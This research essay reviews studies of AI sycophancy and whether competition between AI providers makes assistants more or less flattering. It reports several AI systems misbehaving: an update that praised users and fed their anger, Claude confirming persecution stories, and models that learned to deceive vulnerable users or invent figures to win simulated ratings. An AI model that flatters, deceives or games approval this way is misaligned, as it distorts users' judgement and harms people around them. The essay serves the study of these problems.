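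According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually meant something had gone wrong, but they could also favour agreeable answers.

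Besides complimenting users, the resulting model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, none of which OpenAI had intended.

The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those that OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, largely because people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

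The trial recorded thumbs ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. These measured much the same approval that the new reward had encouraged, so the trial was a poor check on that reward.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

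OpenAI's account of its own mistake is preliminary, and because several things changed at once, it can't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed. Still, it shows that a provider can accidentally release a more flattering agent despite favourable test results. This update was conspicuous enough for OpenAI to notice the problem within two days, but a milder one might have passed the same tests and remained in use.

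Researchers had warned about this kind of training five months earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Averaging ratings across all users could easily hide this.

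However, simulated users are an imperfect guide to real ones. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play their participants, it scored 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy towards the assistant, while the real people scored 1.2. Williams and Carroll's experiment is therefore better evidence of what training on feedback can produce than of how often this happens with real users.

None of these gains depends on having a rival. OpenAI's trial users liked the update with no competing company involved, and Williams and Carroll's models earned their ratings from their own conversations. Even a monopoly's agent would learn to praise the café plan if it were trained only on immediate ratings and praise scored higher.

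## What flattering agents do to users

An assistant that praises the café plan may win approval and mislead the woman, but this is a commons dilemma only if the praise changes her in a way that her other assistants will encounter. The relevant questions for each study of flattered users are therefore whether people's judgement or wants changed, and whether the change would affect how they deal with other agents, or at least with other people. If the first assistant convinces her that the rent is fine, but she would be as glad as ever to hear the truth from the second, the first has harmed her without putting the second at a disadvantage.

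### Judgement after a single conversation

People judge their own quarrels differently after talking to a chatbot that takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what users have done or plan to do. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in every case the forum had ruled against the writer. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included forging a former supervisor's signature on a document.

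The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot set to either endorse or disapprove of their actions.

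After discussing a real conflict with the endorsing chatbot, people felt about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were 10% less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, where people felt 43–62% more in the right and were 21–28% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattering ones.

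Participants rated flattering replies 9–15% higher for quality, trusted their source 6–9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to come back to it with similar questions. Many described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Making the replies warmer did not change their effect on people's judgement. Telling people that a human had written the replies raised trust but did not make the replies more persuasive.

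The answer to the first question is therefore yes. On the second, flattery can harm the other person in the quarrel, who may never get an apology. This is an externality, but it falls on a person rather than another assistant, and the participants did not go on to consult a second assistant.

It is also hard to tell how much of the difference came from flattery. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval, so their results combine the effects of endorsement and criticism. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattery with a neutral chatbot in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. One flattering conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and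 colleagues used different measures, but the result suggests that criticism accounted for part of the gap they found.

### Three weeks of flattery

In their main work, Ibrahim and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, using GPT-4o throughout. They instructed the sycophantic version to support the user's views. For the neutral version, they used a second call to the model to remove any validating language from its replies.

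In one study, 592 people named a friend, partner or relative they would normally ask for advice, then discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots. Those who had the sycophantic one expected that making that person understand them would take more effort. They also felt less need to talk about the problem further. Both differences were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary). Each person had only one conversation, so the study does not show whether the expected effort grows with use.

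The longest study assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that agreement could do harm.

By the end of the study, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot. They did not spend less time with other people or feel significantly less understood by them, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot. Other people's lead over the chatbot was only 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. This smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41%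 of the difference in satisfaction between the groups.

This looks like a preference shift, or at least a change in the standard people use to judge company. It also tentatively suggests that the answer to the second question is yes, because friends and family are rival sources of advice. After weeks of flattery, a candid assistant might seem less satisfying for the same reason that a friend does. The study didn't test this, since each person kept the same chatbot throughout. The drop in satisfaction was also an exploratory result, and three weeks is too short to tell whether it would grow or fade.

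### Distorted judgement among real users

Experiments show what effects flattery can have, but not how often it has them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it makes a user's beliefs less accurate, replaces the user's values with someone else's, or leads to actions that conflict with those values. Because transcripts rarely reveal a user's values, the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning how likely a conversation was to have one of these effects. They used Claude itself to grade this potential. In a check against human graders, over 95% of Claude's grades were within one level of theirs on a four-level scale.

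Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sycophantic validation was the most common cause, more common than fabrication. In some of the worst cases, Claude responded to stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED", and users built more elaborate stories on each reply. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three effects was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

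The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, they seemed to regret something they had done, such as sending a message Claude had drafted. These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

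Users' ratings of such exchanges matter for training. Anthropic reports that, in a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. But users who had come to believe something false and had apparently acted on it still rated their conversations favourably.

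Ratings therefore give a provider some warning about the messages people regret, but little about the false beliefs they still hold. This gap would mislead any provider that trained on such ratings. The size of the bias is uncertain, however, because people who choose to rate a conversation may differ from other users. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

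Some of the users who relied most heavily on Claude dismissed therapy or family support as inadequate. The assistant may have caused this attitude, or the attitude may be why they turned to it. Single transcripts can't show which, or what the same people said to other assistants.

### Why knowing about flattery does not fully protect a user

Some people have become certain of outlandish things over long conversations with chatbots, and a few suspected the chatbot of flattering them but carried on anyway. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this requires any mistake in reasoning. The paper simulates a user who revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to update a probability given new evidence.

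The model can be put in terms of the café. Suppose the plan will in fact fail, and the user starts out 50% sure that it will work. Each round has four steps:

1. She tells the assistant that the plan will work or that it will fail, choosing each in proportion to how strongly she believes it.
2. The assistant looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
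3. It reports one of them. An impartial assistant picks at random, while a flattering one reports whatever best supports what she has just said, even if it has to make something up.
4. She updates her belief.

The parameter π sets the share of rounds in which the assistant flatters the user. If the user assumes the assistant is impartial, each favourable report multiplies her odds that the plan will work by 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. Twelve more favourable reports than unfavourable ones are then enough to make her 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues count this as a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds.

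Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial assistant, but half of the 10,000 simulated conversations ended in one when the assistant always flattered the user. Flattering the user in even a tenth of rounds raised the rate significantly.

Forbidding the assistant to invent evidence reduces the problem, but it can often still mislead the user by choosing which of two true facts to report. If she says that the plan will work, an assistant that always flatters has a supportive fact to report 64% of the time, whereas an impartial assistant would report one only 40% of the time. If she says that the plan will fail, the flattering assistant has a fact that supports her 84% of the time, so it reports good news about the plan only 16% of the time. The overall share of good news depends on which opinion she expresses more often. Once she is more than about 71% sure that the plan will work,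 the next report is more likely to raise her confidence than to lower it.

Chandra and colleagues then made the user aware that the assistant might be flattering her. She knew how flattery worked in the model but not how often this assistant flattered, so she estimated that rate, π, together with the truth about the café. Spirals became much rarer but were still more common than with an impartial assistant when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values of π, the flattery was so obvious that she learned to ignore it. For an informed user, an assistant that flattered using only true facts was harder to detect and more dangerous than one that made things up.

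Knowing that an assistant flatters doesn't fully protect a user, because flattery built on true facts still contains information. If she knows that the assistant always picks the more supportive of two facts, she should expect good news 84% of the time when her plan is sound and 64% of the time when it isn't. Good news should therefore multiply her odds that the plan is sound by 1.3, instead of the 1.5 that would be right for a fact the assistant hadn't selected. She would be wrong to ignore the praise, but even if she weighs it correctly, a run of misleading facts can still give her false confidence.

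The remaining risk is small for this ideal user. Someone who reasons correctly and reaches 99% certainty is wrong at most about once in a hundred times, so her risk of a spiral, averaged over all the values of π she considers possible, can't exceed about 1%. Real people have no such guarantee. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

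The simulation has one user and one assistant, but it implies that the damage would persist if the user switched assistants, because she would keep her belief. If she is 99% certain of a falsehood and switches to an impartial assistant, whose reports point towards the truth three times in five, she needs about 60 reports on average to return to even odds. A second flatterer would keep her certain. The model doesn't include ratings or revenue, so it doesn't show whether the impartial assistant would lose approval during those 60 rounds.

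### When a sycophantic chatbot improves decisions

The largest experiment on choices found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people less extreme. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 US adults ten tasks each from a set of 30, most of them with money at stake. The tasks included investing, forecasting a company's earnings and deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one with an added instruction to make them feel confident in their leaning.

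The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that didn't, and 62% of the arguments it raised in a typical conversation were supportive. It still narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap without a chat. It also made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted it would push people further apart.

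Added flattery cancelled most of the benefit of advice. The more sycophantic chatbot, whose arguments were 77% supportive, left the gap almost as wide as having no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the ordinary chatbot helped because it gave people useful information despite its flattery and may have raised points they would otherwise have neglected. They found no sign that people did better simply because the chat gave them more time to think.

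They also examined whether the market is likely to produce more harmful chatbots. On the supply side, they sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. All of the models gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none matched its more sycophantic one. Sycophancy showed no significant upward trend after 2024. Even if the slight rise they measured were real, models would take about ten years to reach the level of the more sycophantic chatbot, which did not polarise choices either.

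Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only borderline significant. People tended to want AI advice more on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less on moral ones. Frequent AI users benefited more from the ordinary chatbot than others did. People who named sycophancy as a major drawback of AI benefited no more from it than those who didn't.

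This is good evidence against the idea that every sycophantic answer corrupts a user's judgement. We can infer less from it about the woman with the café, because few people's self-image depends much on a three-minute forecasting task. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that flattery may do more harm where a person's identity or ego is involved.

### How much flattery users want

The three sets of experiments seem to disagree about whether people like flattery, but they offered people different alternatives.

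| Study | Alternative to the flattering chatbot | Subject of the conversation | What users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One that disapproved | The user's conduct in a conflict | Flattery, with 13% higher likelihood of returning |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral one and a challenging one | A personal situation | Flattery, which 54.6% of 500 people chose |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary, mildly sycophantic one | Thirty mostly economic decisions | The ordinary one, by 1.5 percentage points |

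In the choice test by Ibrahim and colleagues, people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled chatbots. If they had chosen at random, a third would have picked the sycophantic one. Those who picked it mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

All three results would make sense if people want a limited amount of flattery. In the one-act test, the extra approval b would then be positive when an assistant moves from neutral to mildly flattering, and fall to zero at about the level ordinary chatbots have already reached. Competition for approval would push assistants up to that level and no further. But the topics also differed, so people may want more flattery about their personal lives than about their investments.

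In the feedback games, the outcome depended on whether exposure to flattery makes people want more of it or tire of it. The three-week study found little sign of fatigue. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and this feeling grew faster than it did among users of the neutral one, even though the sycophantic chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. Their other ratings, such as how good they felt afterwards, stayed level or fell slightly. This is some evidence of growing attachment to the sycophantic chatbot, but the researchers did not offer these users more or less flattery at the end to see whether their taste for it had changed.

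Users who regret an action give Claude worse ratings, which could be the beginning of fatigue with flattery, while those who hold a false belief remain satisfied. Flattery may therefore raise or lower approval depending on whether it leads to a failure that the user notices. The woman might tire of flattering assistants once she can't pay the rent, but she will already have signed the lease.

### Whether harm passes between agents

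None of these studies measures harm passing from one AI agent to another. Conlon and Schwardmann come closest, because their participants talked to both the ordinary and the more sycophantic chatbot in random order. If flattery in one conversation had changed how people responded to the next chatbot, the ordinary chatbot's effect should have differed between early and late tasks. The difference was not significant, and the effect showed no trend across the ten positions. This is slight evidence against a carry-over, at least after a few minutes of flattery about unrelated decisions. But they were checking for a flaw in their design, and the comparison measured people's choices rather than how much they approved of a candid chatbot after a flattering one.

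A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could give people either a flattering or a neutral assistant for several weeks, then have everyone discuss a new problem with the same unfamiliar, candid assistant. If the flattered group rated the candid assistant lower than the neutral group did, the first assistant would have harmed the second, and the size of the difference would help to estimate f, the fraction of the damage that spreads. Higher ratings from the flattered group would suggest that people tire of flattery. Repeating the test a month later would give a first estimate of how fast the stock recovers.

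## Whether competition for users makes agents worse or better

Flattery doesn't require competition, because a monopoly's agent can learn it from ratings alone. Competition could still make flattery worse by drawing users away from providers whose agents flatter less, or it could reduce the problem by letting users leave an agent that misleads them. A 2025 experiment is often read as support for the first possibility, while a group of theorems supports the second.

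### Training agents to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, the model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote a pitch for it. In the election task, it turned the biography of a candidate for the US Congress into a short campaign speech. In the social media task, it turned a news article into a post meant to get likes. El and Zou instructed the model to stay faithful to the source in all three tasks.

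The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. Twenty simulated people then each picked one and explained why. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini simulated all twenty using short biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback does the same but also teaches the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages.

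The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new examples per task. With text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of the sales contests, 54.9% of the elections and 52.4% of the social media contests. Qwen won 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%. Another model, gpt-4o, checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table shows the share it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

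| Task and harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

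Nine of the ten rates rose. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social media posts, where the number flagged rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's rate on the same task fell by 29%, even though its posts became more popular. "Disinformation" here means any number that is not in the source. In one example, a post said that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78.

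The abstract is misleading about how gains and harms go together, because two of its three comparisons mix different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The gain came from training Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from training Llama with text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain from text feedback with the harms from training Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which produced a gain of only 2.4%. The social media figures all come from one model and method.

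When the results are correctly matched, gains and harms still mostly rise together. An exception is Qwen's sales training with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% but the win rate improved by less than a tenth of a point.

Most of the extra sales did not depend on the misrepresentation that the checker found. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose by about 0.3 percentage points with text feedback. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, that would explain only 0.3 points of its 5.9-point gain in win rate. If Llama had discarded every flagged pitch and lost all of those contests, its win rate would have fallen by at most 2.6 points, so a provider could have been honest, at least by the checker's standard, and still beaten the untrained version. Populist language would be harder to give up, since the checker flagged it in more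 than a quarter of Qwen's speeches. The checker may also have missed subtler exaggeration, although it agreed with human labels on 88 of 100 sampled messages.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. The trained models again won more contests, but the harms were less consistent. Averaged over both models and methods, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populist language by 19%, while disinformation in speeches did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%. Which harms increase seems to depend on the audience used in training.

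El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of Llama's sales pitches to test whether real people also preferred the trained model's work. Participants chose the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the rate in the simulation. The statistical test probably overstates the result's certainty, because it treats these choices as independent even though each participant made about 24 of them. Participants saw only the two pitches, so they had little chance of noticing an invented detail. El and Zou suggest that real customers might know enough to penalise fabrication, which would weaken the effect.

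### What the rivalry in this experiment consists of

During training, both messages came from the same model, as in ordinary preference training. A company with no competitors could have trained its sales agent exactly as El and Zou did. To measure what rivalry adds, researchers would need to train another group of models on messages rated individually. It would also help to train two different models against each other over several rounds, because El and Zou warn of a "race to the bottom" but trained each model only once.

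The audience also stays the same throughout. Reading a misleading pitch doesn't make Dorothy any less receptive to an honest one, so there is no stock to deplete and no later loss for the agents to share. In the one-act test, L would be zero. El and Zou discuss the possibility that persuasive messages will change people's preferences, but do not test it. Their results are therefore evidence that training on approval can encourage dishonesty, but they provide little evidence about whether agents face a tragedy of the commons.

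### How rivals can keep each other honest

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, argue that competition can give a user what she would get from a perfectly aligned provider, meaning one that wants exactly what she wants. Their game has one user, Alice, and several providers:

1. Each provider commits to a rule for how its agent will converse, much as a company does when it releases a model.
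2. Alice learns the rules and decides how to question the agents, which know things that she does not.
3. After the conversations, she chooses an action.
4. Everyone receives a payoff that depends on her action and on the facts.

Providers in this game care about what Alice does, not whether she likes their agents or even uses them. For example, a drug company might sponsor a medical assistant because it wants doctors to prescribe its drugs.

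The theorems rest on a condition called market alignment. Let u(a, y) be Alice's payoff from action a when the facts are y, and let U_i(a, y) be provider i's. The condition requires weights w_i, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every action and every state of the facts,

|w_1U_1(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

In other words, some weighted average of the providers' payoffs matches hers, apart from a constant and an error of at most ε. Each provider may want something very different from what she wants, as long as their biases cancel out. If every drug company sponsors an assistant, the other assistants' biases can offset each one's bias towards its own company's drug.

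Suppose, in the café example, that a lender runs one assistant and wants the woman to open the café, while a job site runs another and wants her to stay employed.

| | She opens and the plan is sound | She opens and the plan is flawed | She keeps her job |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The woman's payoff** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **The lender's payoff** | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **The job site's payoff** | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

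The average of the two providers' payoffs equals hers, so ε is zero. Suppose the plan has a 40% chance of being sound and only the assistants can tell whether it is. Without a rival, the lender would do best to recommend opening every time the plan is sound and two-thirds of the time when it is flawed. A recommended plan would then be equally likely to be sound or flawed, which is just enough to persuade her to open. Her average payoff would be 0.5, the same as if she had never asked.

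If the job site promised to tell her the truth, her average payoff would rise to 0.58, so she would switch to its assistant. The job site's own payoff would also rise, from 0.26 to 0.46, because she would no longer open a café with a flawed plan.

The proof generalises this step. Because the providers' payoffs average out to Alice's, anything that leaves her worse off than an aligned agent would also leaves the providers worse off on average. At least one of them would therefore gain by offering what the aligned agent would offer. It follows that in every Nash equilibrium,

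Alice's payoff ≥ V − 2ε

where V is what she would get from a perfectly aligned provider.

Collina and colleagues prove this bound in two settings. In the first, Alice consults all the agents, and the theorem assumes that an aligned agent could show her which action is best. In the second, she evaluates every agent and then uses only the one that serves her best. Here the theorem requires no assumption about how much an aligned agent could teach her.

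A third theorem covers a less capable user who reports her beliefs honestly and tends to choose better actions, though not always the best one. Its guarantee includes further losses that shrink very slowly as conversations get longer. With two possible actions, the formula requires about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to keep the error in her estimates below 0.1 with 99% probability. This is a worst-case bound, and real conversations might do much better, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

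### When the biases don't cancel

The result changes if all the assistants are biased in the same direction. Suppose three assistants all have the lender's payoffs. By the definition above, ε is then 0.15, and the theorem guarantees the woman only 0.28, which is less than the 0.5 she could get without advice. In one equilibrium, all three recommend opening too often, because each already gets its highest possible payoff and would gain nothing by advising her more honestly.

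This case is closer to the problem of flattery than the case of the lender and the job site is. Companies may have different politics or sponsors, and competition could cancel out those biases. But if they all earn more from users who feel praised, they all have an incentive to praise users, which no weighted average removes.

Collina and colleagues suggest that biases might also cancel by accident. If each company tries to build an aligned agent and misses in a random direction, the average of many attempts will be close to the target. With two actions and two possible states of the facts, 254 providers are enough under their formula to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and average out to zero. Flattery does not seem to meet these conditions, since all 54 models in the comparison by Conlon and Schwardmann raised more arguments for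 the user's view than against it.

The providers also have to respond to each other. In one example from the paper, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose payoffs add up to hers. If each lawyer chooses a strategy as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing and the defence lawyer reveals only part of the truth. The judge then gets an average payoff of 5/3, compared with 2 if she knew everything. She would get the same 5/3 by convicting every defendant without listening to either lawyer, so having two advisers with opposite biases helps her only once they compete.

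Alice must know how each agent behaves, draw the right conclusions from what it tells her and act on them correctly. To pick the best agent, she must also work out how well each would serve her across all the questions she will face. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised and acknowledge that these demands are unrealistic.

Their experiments mostly test whether market alignment is plausible. They had gpt-4.1-mini judge 1,000 ethical scenarios from the viewpoint of an ordinary person, and used its scores as the user's preferences. They then had it judge the same scenarios under 100 reworded prompts, which stood in for imperfectly aligned providers. The best weighted combination of the 100 had about half the squared error of the best single one. When the target was people's average film ratings, the best combination reduced the error by about three-quarters. A plain average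 did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single model. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires that suitable weights exist but not that anyone knows them.

In a test on opinion polls, weighted combinations of nine language models' answers also came closer to individual people's answers than any single model's did. These experiments measure models' answers to opinion questions, which may be very different from what the models' providers gain when a user acts on advice.

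A final experiment simulated the competition among up to six providers, represented by tables of payoffs. They took turns improving their offers to the user until none could gain by changing its offer. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound, and in most cases it rose significantly when a second provider joined the first. The simulation used no language models, so it does not show that real agents would find these strategies.

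### Many users, and agents that treat each one differently

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend the game to many users who want different things. They assume that each provider's payoff is a sum of parts, one for each user's action, and that each user's payoff is close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her.

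If providers can personalise their agents, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with an aligned provider that knew only what all the providers know. Personalisation helps because a provider can win over one user with better information without changing what it tells anyone else. Collina and colleagues compare this to a result by the economists Thisse and Vives, in which firms that charge each customer a different price drive all their prices down by competing.

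An anonymous agent, such as an open model that anyone can download, has to follow the same rule with everyone. This can leave users with no useful information, even under the same assumptions. In a numerical example based on the paper's proof, two users each try to guess a number from 1 to 25. A correct guess is worth 1, a wrong one is worth nothing, and abstaining is worth 0.05. Without help, guessing is worth 0.04 on average, so both users abstain.

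Two providers know the number that users A and B can try to guess. The first provider gains 1/3 if A guesses correctly and 2/3 if B abstains. The second gains 1/3 if B guesses correctly and 2/3 if A abstains. Both users can hear whatever either provider reveals. If both providers stay silent, both users abstain and each provider gets 2/3. If either reveals the number, both users guess correctly and each provider gets only 1/3. So both providers stay silent, and the users get 0.05 each instead of 1.

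It is also an equilibrium for both providers to reveal the number, since neither can gain by going silent when users would ask the other. The theorem therefore shows only that an anonymous market can fail through silence, not that it must.

Collina and colleagues also give a stronger condition under which anonymous agents work well. Each provider's payoff must be close to a weighted sum of the users' payoffs, and one way of conversing, such as revealing everything, must be best for everybody. Even then, a single new user can leave existing users worse off. In their example, a provider tells its only user everything but goes silent when a second user arrives whom it wants to keep uninformed, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3. With personalised agents, the original users keep their guarantee.

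In a test of both conditions on opinion polls, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, the weaker condition held approximately, though more closely for some groups than for others. Errors under the stronger condition were about 40% larger.

Personalisation can make agents better at flattery. Williams and Carroll's models could single out vulnerable users only because they treated people differently. Personalisation helps Alice in the theorem because she can tell which agent serves her best, but a user who can't tell may get an agent that has learned which compliments work on her.

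### How a better model can leave users worse off

Competition can also serve users poorly even when they judge quality perfectly. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies a market in which platforms choose which AI model to offer, and each user goes to the platform whose model scores highest by her own preferences. A platform's payoff is the share of users it attracts, weighted by how highly they score its model.

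In one example, two platforms serve two equally large groups of users. The first model scores 0.90 with group A and 0.35 with group B, while the second scores 0.85 and 0.80. Each platform offers a different model. Group A uses the first and group B uses the second, so users' average score is 0.85. When a third model becomes available, both platforms adopt it and the average falls to 0.84.

A third model that scored 0.91 with group A and 0.77 with group B would have this effect. It has the best average of the three, and it takes group A away from the first model. The platform that offers the second model still has all of group B, which is worth 0.40 to it, but it would get 0.42 by switching to the new model and sharing both groups. Group B would then lose the model it preferred.

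Adding platforms can also fail to help. Some markets never settle, because each platform's best choice keeps changing as the others change theirs. Wei and colleagues also cite work by Jagadeesan and colleagues in which making individual prediction models more accurate leaves users worse off once the models compete.

The welfare loss in the example is small and does not come from deception or changing preferences. The example matters because it shows that competition can make products more alike. Market alignment becomes easier to satisfy as providers' aims become more varied, but these platforms all share the aim of attracting users. Adding more such platforms would not supply the opposing biases that keep agents honest in the theorems.

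### What users choose by

The experiment and the theorems conflict less than their titles suggest, because in both, agents move towards whatever the audience selects for. Alice selects by her true payoff and reasons correctly about how each agent behaves, so the agents have to inform her. El and Zou's audience selects by its first impression of two messages and can't check them, so the agents learn to make a good impression.

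The theorem about choosing a single agent would hold equally well if Alice's approval replaced her payoff. If she always chose the assistant that pleased her most, and some combination of the providers' aims matched her approval, competition would bring her approval close to its maximum. How much she benefited would depend on how closely her approval tracked her payoff, which it would probably do better for code she can run than for advice about a café.

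In the commons model, agents also change what users choose by. The theorems rule this out by assumption, since a conversation can change what Alice believes but not what she wants. An invented example shows what happens without that assumption. Suppose the woman scores an assistant by a mixture of benefit and praise, with weight m on praise:

score = (1 − m) × benefit + m × praise

A candid assistant provides a benefit of 1 and no praise, while a flattering one provides a benefit of 0.6 and praise of 1. She prefers the candid assistant when m is below about 0.29. If m is 0.2, for example, the candid assistant scores 0.80 and the flattering one 0.68. Competition then works as Collina and colleagues hope, because any provider whose agent starts flattering her will lose her.

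Suppose that each month of flattery raises m by 0.05 and each month of candour lowers it by the same amount. If m reaches 0.4, the flattering assistant scores 0.76 and the candid one 0.60. Competition then rewards flattery, which raises m further. The initial rise in m could come from an accident like the GPT-4o update, or from a product she has to use at work.

Competition also makes recovery harder. Three months of candour would bring m back down to 0.25, where she would again prefer honest advice. A provider with no rivals could keep her through those months, but one with rivals would probably lose her to a flatterer in the first month. If it did keep her, every other candid assistant would benefit from her restored judgement without having helped restore it.

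## Simulated AI agents sharing a resource that can run out

Researchers have put AI agents in charge of many simulated resources, nearly always things like fish, apples or electricity. These simulations test how agents treat a commons. They can't settle whether a user's preferences are a commons, because that depends on how flattery changes people. They do test an assumption in the models of competing assistants. In those models, every agent knows how much its own exploitation will harm it later and holds back when the harm is too great, but real agents may not work that out.

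### Agents that learn by trial and error

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is a single choice, but a herder has to learn to hold back day after day. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built two games with this feature, one about gathering fruit and one about hunting in a pack. In these games, which they call sequential social dilemmas, the incentives resemble those of the prisoner's dilemma, but an agent cooperates through its overall way of acting rather than any single move. Each agent learned separately and in its own interest, using its own neural network to estimate how much future reward an action would bring. The researchers varied how plentiful the resource was, among other things, and found that competition over it could lead the agents into conflict.

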